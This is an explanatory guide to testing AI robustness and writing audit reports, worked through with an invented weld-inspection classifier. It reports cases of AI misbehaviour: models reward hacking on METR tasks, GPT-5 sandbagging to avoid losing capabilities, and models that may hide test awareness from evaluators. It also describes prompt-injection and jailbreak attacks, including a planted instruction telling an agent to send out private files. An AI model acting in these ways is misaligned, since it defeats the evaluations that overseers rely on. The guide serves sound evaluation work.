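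Robust accuracy is also a limited guide to whether a model judges images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on images built from its own disagreements. The average had to be near 50%, because each person's choice matched exactly one of the two models. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that testers should measure robustness and agreement with people separately.

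### Formal and statistical guarantees

Attack tests can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these tests, which give upper bounds on robustness, with formal verification, which gives lower bounds. A formal verifier takes one input and a limit on how much it can change, and tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the model's answer. Most practical methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. Statistical verification aims only to bound the probability that a random change causes a failure.

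Randomised smoothing combines a proof with sampling. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, which they call the base classifier. They add random noise to a photograph, classify many noisy copies and return the most common answer. This procedure is itself a new classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$. Its answer can't change under any alteration smaller than the certified radius

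$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where alterations are measured with $p = 2$. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common answer, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 1.16. If only 80% of the noisy copies get the same answer and the other 20% share another, it shrinks to 0.42.

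The proof uses the least favourable classifier that fits the known probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary, and a change of size $\|\delta\|$ lowers the probability of the common answer to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. The answer stays the same as long as this probability is above one half, or equivalently $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester classifies many noisy copies, computes a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ and puts it into the formula, or abstains if the bound is not above one half. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The sample size limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get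 the same answer, the bound on $p_A$ is only 0.99993 and the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

In the original ImageNet experiments, one smoothed classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of photographs. Another, built with more noise, had an ordinary accuracy of 44% and was both correct and certified at radius 3.0 for 12% of photographs.

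The certificate applies only to $g$, so a plant that runs $f$ alone to save time has no guarantee. It also covers only very small changes. Cohen and colleagues measure pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and a photograph 224 pixels square has about 150,000 colour values. Brightening every value by 1/255 is a change of size 1.5, which is outside a radius of 1. Such a certificate is evidence of robustness to an attacker who alters a few pixels, but it is almost no use for a claim about blur or lighting.

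### Repeated attempts on language models and agents

A conversation has no obvious perturbation radius, so testers of language models usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. For a chat model, an attempt might be one prompt that asks for forbidden help. For an agent, it is usually a whole task, perhaps one involving a web page with a planted instruction to send private files to a stranger. The tester has to define success beforehand, because counting every run in which the agent opens the files gives a higher rate than counting only the runs in which it sends them.

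A single-attempt rate can look reassuring, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. One company could therefore report 1% and another 63% for the same safeguard, if the first measures success per attempt and the second measures it per attacker with 100 attempts.

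Real attempts are seldom independent, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose half of the requests always fail and the other half succeed 2% of the time, so the average is still 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker succeeds with about 43% of them, instead of the 63% expected if every attempt had a 1% chance. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never do, and repeated attempts don't help. A model set to give the same answer to the same prompt behaves like this when the attacker merely repeats the prompt.

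An attacker who learns from earlier attempts does better than the formula predicts. A refusal may reveal which word triggered the filter, and the next prompt can avoid it. The AI Security Institute's single attack pattern against GPT-5.5 took effort to find, but after that the outcomes were clearly not independent. The defender can also change the odds by closing an account after several suspicious prompts.

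So testers should measure repeated attempts directly. They can give each request a fixed number of attempts, count the requests with at least one success, and report that number beside the single-attempt rate. The same row should give the attack budget, including the attempts allowed, the tokens or money spent, the attacker's skill, and whether the attacker could adapt after a refusal. If a figure for 1,000 attempts was calculated from 10 attempts using the formula, it relies on a guess that attempts are independent, and the report should say so.

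A test that finds no failures still leaves the failure rate uncertain. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. Such a result would be unusual if the rate were above 1%, but it is compatible with any lower rate. The usual shortcut is that zero failures in $n$ trials gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 300 trials, a two-sided interval of the kind used below gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3%. A system that handles 100,000 requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day at a failure rate of 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

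These limits, too, assume that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten repeats of each of 30 requests, and every repeat of a request gives the same result, the tester effectively has 30 trials and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

### The weld classifier's first results

The invented plant tests version 1 on 2,000 photographs, first as they are and then with motion blur at severity 3. The classifier gets 1,920 of the clean photographs right (96.0%) and 1,760 of the blurred ones (88.0%).

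To judge the claim, the testers need an interval around each percentage. They use the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

$\hat{p}$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ is the number of photographs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 1,760 correct answers out of 2,000, the interval runs from 86.5% to 89.4%. The claim requires the lower end to be at least 90%, so the classifier fails the overall mark. It would have needed 1,827 correct answers, or 91.35%, to pass.

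One camera supplied 200 of the photographs, and under blur the classifier got 150 of them right, or 75%, with an interval from 68.6% to 80.5%. The lower end must be at least 80% for each camera, so the classifier fails this requirement too. The overall interval lies entirely below 90%, which is good evidence that the true overall accuracy is too low. The interval for this camera just reaches 80%, so the true accuracy on its photographs might conceivably be acceptable, but the developer has to show that it is, and this result is not enough to do so.

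The overall figure does not reveal the weak camera, which took a tenth of the photographs but accounts for 50 of the 240 errors. If the classifier had scored 96% under blur on the other cameras (1,728 of 1,800) and had only guessed on this one (100 of 200), the total would have been 1,828, and the system would have passed the overall mark by one photograph.

When a tester compares many cameras, one will score lowest even if they are all equally good, but this camera's gap is too wide to explain that way. At the other cameras' combined rate of 89.4%, the classifier would have got about 179 of this camera's blurred photographs right, with random variation of only 4 or 5 either way. The results on sharp photographs help narrow down the problem. The classifier got 190 of this camera's 200 right, close to its rate elsewhere, so blur lowered its accuracy by 20 points on this camera and about 7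 on the rest.

Even if the plant switched off the weak camera, the classifier would still miss the overall mark. On all the other cameras, it got 1,610 of 1,800 blurred photographs right, and the lower end of the confidence interval is 87.9%. By comparison, the aircraft-inspection system in EASA's report has a target of 95% accuracy in finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes.

The smallest useful results table gives the counts, so that readers can recalculate the other figures. It needs a row for clean inputs, a row for each severity and subgroup, and the budget of any attack. It should also list tests that were not run, because readers may mistake a missing row for a pass. In the plant's full table, the other cameras would each have their own rows.

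| Condition | Severity or attack budget | Group | Correct / total | Accuracy | 95% interval | Lower end required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | All cameras | 1,920 / 2,000 | 96.0% | 95.0–96.8% | No mark set | For reference |
| Clean | None | Weak camera | 190 / 200 | 95.0% | 91.0–97.3% | No mark set | For reference |
| Motion blur | Severity 3 | All cameras | 1,760 / 2,000 | 88.0% | 86.5–89.4% | 90% | Fail |
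| Motion blur | Severity 3 | Weak camera | 150 / 200 | 75.0% | 68.6–80.5% | 80% | Fail |
| Motion blur | Severity 3 | Other cameras combined | 1,610 / 1,800 | 89.4% | 87.9–90.8% | No mark set | For reference |
| Deliberate attack | No budget set | All cameras | Not tested | – | – | Outside the claim | No evidence |

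## Checking that the results are valid

The intervals in the weld table allow for chance in the choice of photographs, but not for mistakes in the test. Suppose a bug in the blurring software left half of the 2,000 photographs sharp, and the classifier got 960 of the sharp ones and 800 of the blurred ones right. The report would still give 1,760 correct, or 88.0%, with an interval correctly calculated from those counts, but accuracy under blur would be 80%. Rechecking the arithmetic can't reveal this bug, but looking at a few dozen of the pictures the classifier received probably would.

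Attack tests are especially prone to such errors, since a weak attack makes the defence look strong.

### Attacks too weak to test the defence

PGD and similar attacks rely on the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each pixel. Some defences make the gradient useless to the attack but leave the model just as easy to fool. The attack then fails, and the tester records a high robust accuracy even though some changes within the budget would still fool the model.

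Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients. When the researchers adapted their attacks, six of the seven failed completely and one failed partly, all within the threat models their developers had stated. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the seven. One of the other two defences, which trained the network on adversarial examples made with PGD, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and its developers' claims held up.

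The same paper lists five signs that an attack isn't working properly:

- A one-step attack beats an attack that takes many steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model beats one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These five signs help catch a bad test, but their absence doesn't show that a test was good. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a trend of treating them as a sufficient test, although some spoiled gradients produce none of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) offers a longer checklist and warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it. Two of its checks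 take little effort. One doubles the number of steps to see whether the attack has finished improving, and the other runs the attack on an undefended copy of the model, where it should succeed.

Their main demand is for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs against one particular defence, knowing how it works. Almost no developers of new defences did this in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 of the recent defences they tried, using only well-known tools, even though most of these defences had come with adaptive tests. The original testers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which means that a standard test cannot replace them.

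*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, the standard package, succeeded on at most 52% of a set of small images, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded on more than 85%. It also warns that adapted attacks can have bugs. An attack that ran in $k$ stages could alter pixels by up to $k$ times the permitted 8/255, which would make a defence look weaker than it is. A tester can catch this by measuring how much the altered images differ from the originals.

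The report should describe the attacks, their settings and the attacker's assumed knowledge, and plot success against the budget. It should also mention the attacks that failed. An auditor gets a better idea of how hard the evaluators tried from "two people spent two weeks on six different approaches" than from "we used AutoAttack".

### Defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two of the defences,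 a benchmark's fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The evaluation also included a contest with over 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, an automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A tester who relies on even a decent automated attack can therefore overestimate a system's robustness.

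These results don't show how much effort it takes to break each defence. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether the defences could be broken at all. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every system tested remained vulnerable, but that the time its testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules grew from minutes to several hours between model generations. A well-funded attacker's success rate would not reflect that improvement.

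*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that testing before release regularly misses failures that appear later, and cites a public contest that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

*Position* (2025) argues that robustness is harder to define and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 and the model mislabels the image. With a chat model, someone has to judge whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was useful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) objects to an earlier finding that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of the supposedly forbidden requests weren't harmful, so getting an answer was weak evidence that the attack worked. *Concerns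 in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that the number of attempts, how testers combine them and the choice of judge can all change a benchmark's conclusions.

Sending the same requests with no attack provides a simple control. If the model answers 60% of them without the attack and 70% with it, "70% attack success" is misleading, and the report should give both figures.

### Contamination

OpenAI's playbook lists five further hazards: contamination, broken problems, refusals, reward hacking and sandbagging. Its examples come from tests of what language models can do and how they behave, not from robustness tests, but robustness tests can go wrong in the same ways.

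Contamination means that the model saw the test items or their answers in training, or can look them up during the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination on 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI had one model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some of the problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. The check shows that a model was exposed to a problem, but it doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the model's score.

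Models can also pass a test by looking up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped a successor test, SWE-bench Pro, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own change histories.

For the weld classifier, contamination would most likely come from having one photograph of a weld in the training set and another of the same weld in the test set. Blurring the test photograph doesn't fix this, because the classifier has still been trained on that weld. The plant should divide its data by weld rather than by photograph and search for near-duplicates. The report should then include the number found and the accuracy without them.

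### Broken test items

OpenAI's audit of the same 500 problems also gives a rate of flawed problems, which is easy to misquote because it covers only the 138 that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these, and 59.4% were flawed. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole set is flawed, and the share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail, such as a function name, that the problem description never mentioned.

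OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

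Adding the 30% back to a score would not correct it, because some of the faults make correct work fail, while others let incomplete work pass because the tests check too little. The engineers considered tests that check too little the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. By the agents' count, about 23% of tasks are broken in ways that should mostly make them harder. A model that passed all the other tasks and none of these would score about 77%. The best models score 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks too, perhaps by guessing the missing details or by having seen them.

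A plant has the same problem when photographs are mislabelled or so blurred that no inspector could see the weld. The weld classifier fell 67 correct answers short of its overall pass mark. If an inspector rechecked its 240 errors and decided that 67 of the labels were wrong, the classifier would pass. But rechecking only the errors can raise the score and never lower it, so the inspector also needs to recheck a random sample of the photographs marked correct, without seeing the classifier's answers. The report should give the number of items rechecked in each group, the number changed, and the score before and after.

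### Refusals

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question correctly. If testers count refusals as errors, they may understate what the model can do, and if they leave refusals out, they grade it only on the questions it answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30% if refusals count as errors and 75% if they are left out.

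SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had to account for refusals when it compared an unreleased OpenAI model with earlier ones on two sets of questions. Two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in those sets but did better than the new model on the ones they answered. SecureBio reports scores corrected for refusals and how often the two models refused. Readers need both, because a score based on a tenth of the questions is a weak basis for ranking models.

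An industrial classifier refuses when it answers "unknown" or sends a photograph to a person. It can look very robust to blur if it passes every difficult photograph to the operator. Carlini and colleagues want developers of classifiers that can refuse to show how accuracy on clean inputs changes with the rejection threshold. Similarly, a safeguard filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the report should include the number of harmless requests it blocked.

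### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score through a shortcut that the testers didn't intend. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's horizon was roughly 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and when METR excluded them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

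The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the model a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. The lower figure is more defensible, though it may be too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly.

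The only dependable check is to read what the system did, starting with successes that look too good. The report should include how many successes the reviewers disqualified and why, and the result before and after those disqualifications.

A program that searches for successful attacks usually gets its score from another model, which judges whether the answer was harmful. The program can find attacks that fail against the defence but that the judge wrongly counts as successful, which makes the defence look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

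An image classifier can learn a shortcut. For example, if one camera took most of the training photographs of defective welds, the classifier might learn to recognise that camera's background instead of the defects. Testers can check for this by covering the weld in each photograph and running the test again. If accuracy stays well above chance, the classifier is relying on something other than the weld.

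### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. One form of this is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities.

Apollo later gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. OpenAI says that the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. It found no such signs in matched samples without the incentive. The model may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test, and nobody knows how it would have behaved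 otherwise.

A lower percentage in the next model wouldn't show whether the model had improved or its problems had become harder to detect. Forkast quotes Apollo's caution about GPT-5.6 Sol that less stated awareness could mean either less awareness or awareness that evaluators can't see. Similarly, METR (2026) says it might worry more if the same model's successors showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection.

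Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who thinks "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks for some very long-term goal.

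Testers can make the test resemble ordinary use, compare matched versions with and without the cue that suggests a test, and read the model's reasoning where the developer provides it. The report should state how often the model seemed aware of the test, how testers detected this, and how the model behaved in samples with and without signs of awareness. A weld classifier can't recognise a test, but staff who know about the test can still affect the result. For example, if the maintenance crew cleans the lenses that morning, the result won't show how the classifier performs with lenses in their usual condition.

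### Harness, budget and lower bounds

The harness and the token budget can change a result even when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's own tests of hacking skill, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of a long task. AISI found that a tenfold increase in the token budget improved results by up to 59%. That figure is the largest gain, so readers shouldn't use it to correct other scores.

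AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

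The Decoder reports that in later AISI research, extra budget helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code. On a set of medical tasks, however, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

A small budget can be a reasonable choice. AISI caps its own time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do, and says that it keeps the results comparable. Readers can't tell this from the horizon alone, so the report needs to state the limits on tokens, time and attempts, and show results at several budgets.

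Cost per success is also worth reporting. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average. If 2% of attempts succeeded (an invented rate), each success would cost $500, which is cheap for a criminal who expects to steal $50,000.

If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, a capability score is only a lower bound, and an inflated score isn't even that. METR's 13 hours for GPT-5.4 was not a lower bound on honest performance, as the fall to 6 hours shows. Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound even when more steps no longer help the attack, because a different attack might do better. The blur test on welds gives an ordinary estimate, which could be too high or too low, because nobody searched for the worst blur.

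### OpenAI's interest in its own advice

Some of the playbook's advice benefits the company that wrote it. A stronger harness, fewer broken items and a correction for refusals all tend to raise a model's scores, which helps to sell the model. On dangerous skills such as hacking, however, higher scores bring more restrictions. The playbook also includes material that a company seeking only flattering numbers would have left out. Its advice on reward hacking halved GPT-5.4's time horizon, and the second coding audit led OpenAI to retract its own recommendation.

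Other sources support much of the list. AISI's experiments support the advice on budgets and on disclosing them. METR described reward hacking on its own tasks in June 2025, almost a year before the playbook, and Apollo found sandbagging either before then or soon after, with GPT-5. The demand for attacks that fit the defence goes back to the academic work on images. This support isn't fully independent. METR takes no payment for evaluations but accepts free access and tokens from the companies, and Nasr's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

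The rates of broken items are less well supported, because OpenAI ran both audits itself. OpenAI also asks evaluators to include a run in Codex, which favours its own product. AISI's results support using a capable harness, but not Codex in particular.

The most doubtful advice is that too large an attack budget overstates the danger. This is true if the threat model limits the attacker, and Carlini and colleagues agree that a fair attack stays within the defence's stated threat model. But they also want testers to assume an attacker who will take as long as necessary, and a company that assumes an attacker with a small budget will get a better result. An auditor should ask who chose the budget and how doubling it changes the attack's success rate.

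## What the report and its supporting records should contain

The testers have to write down what they did and why, and keep the files somebody else would need to check their work, because the person who chose an attack budget may have left by the time an auditor asks about it. Most people read only the report. The supporting records (data, logs, code, versions and raw outputs) usually stay with the testers or the developer, who should be able to produce them on request.

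### The contents list

Owotogbe and colleagues want the report to include the audit's objective, the claim, the methods, the evidence, the main findings, known limitations, unresolved problems and follow-up actions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds questions about the people who did the work and when the result goes out of date. The table below combines the two and puts the conclusion first, since many readers will stop there. The right-hand column shows what the invented plant would enter for its weld classifier.

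| Part | Question for this part | Entry for the weld classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and conclusion | Did the system meet its claim? | No. Version 1 missed both pass marks |
| Claim | What did the developer promise, and who fixed the pass mark, and when? | The signed claim, word for word, with its date |
| System identity | Exactly what did the testers test? | Version 1 and the resizing software, with version numbers |
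| Data and their origin | Where did the inputs and labels come from? | 2,000 photographs, each with its camera, date, weld number and labeller |
| Methods | Could somebody else do the same test? | Blur settings, order of processing, software versions |
| Results | What did the testers observe? | Counts, percentages and intervals for every camera |
| Validity checks | Could a mistake in the test explain the results? | Blurred pictures inspected by eye, search for near-duplicates, labels rechecked |
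| Findings and severity | What is wrong, and how serious is it? | Accuracy under blur is too low overall, and much lower on one camera |
| Limitations | What can't a reader conclude? | Nothing about attacks, stronger blur, or blur in poor light |
| Repairs | What has anyone changed as a result? | Nothing yet |
| Residual risk | Who has accepted or refused the risk that remains? | Nobody yet. The quality manager has to decide |
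| Authorship and conflicts | Who did the work, and who chose and paid them? | Plant staff who did not build the classifier |
| Expiry | When does the conclusion stop applying? | At the first change listed in the claim, or after 12 months |

The summary should give the result, the pass mark and the main limits in words a plant manager can follow. For the weld classifier, the testers might write: "Version 1 does not meet its claim. On photographs with severity-3 motion blur it was right 88.0% of the time (95% interval 86.5–89.4%), and the claim requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 90%. On one camera it was right only 75% of the time. Nobody has tested it against deliberate attacks."

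To turn a low score into a finding, the testers have to describe the weakness, the conditions that bring it out, the evidence and the severity. For the weak camera, the evidence is 50 errors in 200 blurred photographs, against 10 in the same 200 when sharp. The severity depends on how often that camera's photographs are so blurred and on how many of the 50 errors are missed defects rather than false alarms, so the report should give both figures. It should also define any label such as "high", so that the engineer and the auditor read it the same way. The testers may suspect that a loose mounting is the cause, but Owotogbe and colleagues want evidence for any claimed cause, and they warn that methods for explaining a model's decisions can be unstable or misleading.

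A limitation is most useful when the testers tie it to a figure. "The weak camera supplied only 200 photographs, so the interval around its accuracy is 12 points wide" is more informative than "further data would be beneficial". Staufer and colleagues contrast two published reports. The report on Aya, a multilingual language model from Cohere, discusses weaknesses in its prompting and limits on how far others could reproduce the work. OpenAI's report on its o1 model discusses only limits on what the company tested, not weaknesses in how it tested.

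The testers should also list their assumptions and the time and money they had. The plant assumes, for example, that blur at severity 3 resembles the blur its production line causes. If that is wrong, 88.0% is still a correct measurement, but it is a poor guide to how the system will handle future photographs from the line. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to state their resources and, if a shortage forced them to run fewer tests, to narrow the conclusion to match.

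A first report should include entries for repairs and residual risk, even though they will be nearly empty. Without these headings, a reader can't tell whether nobody has repaired anything or the repairs went unrecorded. For the expiry entry, the testers can copy the list of changes from the claim. Staufer and colleagues also want the report to include how long the result should remain relevant if none of those changes happens.

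### Following one figure back

An auditor who wants to check the reported accuracy of 88.0% starts with the results table, which lists 1,760 correct answers out of 2,000. Next to that row, the testers have written the name of the results file and the version of the script that counted the correct answers.

Each of the file's 2,000 lines records one photograph's number, its camera, the correct label, the classifier's raw score and the resulting answer. In an invented example, an inspector labelled the weld in photograph 1,204 defective. The classifier gave "defective" a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so it answered "sound" and the script counted an error. The raw score is worth keeping because the plant can then work out the effect of a different threshold, such as 0.4, without running the classifier again, though it would need new photographs to judge that threshold fairly.

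After reading the line in the file, the auditor looks at the picture, both as the camera took it and as the classifier received it. This would expose the bug imagined earlier, which left half the photographs sharp. With that bug, the chance that ten photographs picked at random would all be blurred is about one in a thousand.

To recreate the blurred version of photograph 1,204, the auditor needs the blur software, its version, its settings and the random seed. The software might choose the direction of motion blur at random for each picture. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so using the same seed with the same software and settings gives photograph 1,204 the same blur as before. Without the seed, the auditor can produce a similar blur but can't tell whether a change in the model's answer comes from the new direction or from something else.

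The auditor also needs the model file, because two different files can both be called "Version 1". Owotogbe and colleagues want the records to show where the data came from, how people labelled them, and whether anyone later filtered, merged, relabelled or transformed them. If an inspector changed the label of photograph 1,204 after seeing the classifier's answer, the auditor should be able to find that out.

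They ask for similar records once the system is in use. Its logs should let an auditor reconstruct a failure from the inputs, outputs, model version, settings and any alerts. Somebody has to decide how long to keep the logs, because a plant that deletes them after a month can't use them to investigate a weld that fails after a year.

For a language model, a full transcript takes the place of a line in the results file. It includes the developer's instructions to the model, the user's prompts, every tool call, the replies, the verdict of whoever judged them, the date and the exact model version. The transcript may be the only evidence left if the supplier withdraws the model.

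### Rerunning the analysis and repeating the test

An auditor can rerun the analysis on the saved answers in a few minutes, without access to the model. The result should match the report exactly, with 1,760 correct answers and an interval from 86.5% to 89.4%. Any difference means there is an error in the script, the file or the report.

Repeating the test means running the classifier again and collecting new answers. If the auditor uses the same photographs, settings and seed, nearly all the answers should be the same. A few might change, because different processors round numbers slightly differently and some scores lie very close to the threshold. If the auditor uses 2,000 new photographs from the same cameras, the total will differ by chance. With a true accuracy near 88%, two such results will usually be within about 2 percentage points of each other:

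$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12}{2000}} \approx 0.020$$

A repeat test that gives 86.5% is consistent with the original result, but one that gives 84% needs an explanation. This comparison is impossible if the testers leave out the number of photographs.

Neither exercise is certain to catch a mistake in the method. If the auditor uses the plant's faulty blur software, the repeat will have the same fault. Looking at the pictures and having somebody rewrite the blurring step from the report's description both help. The rewrite also shows whether the description is complete.

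The search for an attack is much harder to repeat than the attack itself. If two people found a way past a safeguard in two weeks, another pair might find nothing in the same time, or find something worse. An auditor can more easily replay the successful attack, provided the testers saved it and the developer still has the same version of the system. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders reproduce every result, because the model, the software around it or the test questions may be private.

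### What tamper-evident records prove

The auditor is relying on files that the plant has held since the test. Records are tamper-evident if altering them leaves a mismatch that others can detect. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel in a photograph gives a completely different hash, and with a sound modern method nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. In a log, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. Someone who edits the answer for photograph 1,204 then has to recalculate every later hash.

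A plant that holds the entire log could change it and recalculate the hashes in seconds. It should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor, on the day of the test. If the auditor calculates the same hash from the log a year later, nobody has changed the log since that day.

This does not prove that the entries were true. If an inspector mislabelled a weld, the log preserves the wrong label perfectly.

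The log may also be incomplete, because the plant may have run other tests without recording them. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy under blur is exactly 90%. On a fresh set of 2,000 photographs, it has about a 2% chance of getting the 1,827 correct answers needed to pass overall. If the plant tries ten fresh sets, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 20%, and the plant can log only that pass. The plant can make such selective reporting harder by sending the auditor the test plan and a hash of the chosen photographs beforehand. But it could still have practised on those photographs in private, and only an outsider who supplies the photographs can rule that out.

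A hash of the tested model doesn't show that the plant uses that model. The auditor has to calculate the hash of the file on the production line and compare the two hashes, which takes little effort.

### How much support the requirements have

Many of the demands above are among the 44 requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues published in October 2026. They selected 74 of 2,890 literature records and surveyed 128 practitioners. Of the practitioners' 5,504 ratings of the 43 requirements that came from the literature, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". The requirement to document risks, evidence and conclusions had the third-highest agreement, at 86.7%. Agreement was 84.4% for logging, 81.3% for records of where data came from and 76.6% for dashboards, which two respondents warned shouldn't replace a documented body of evidence.

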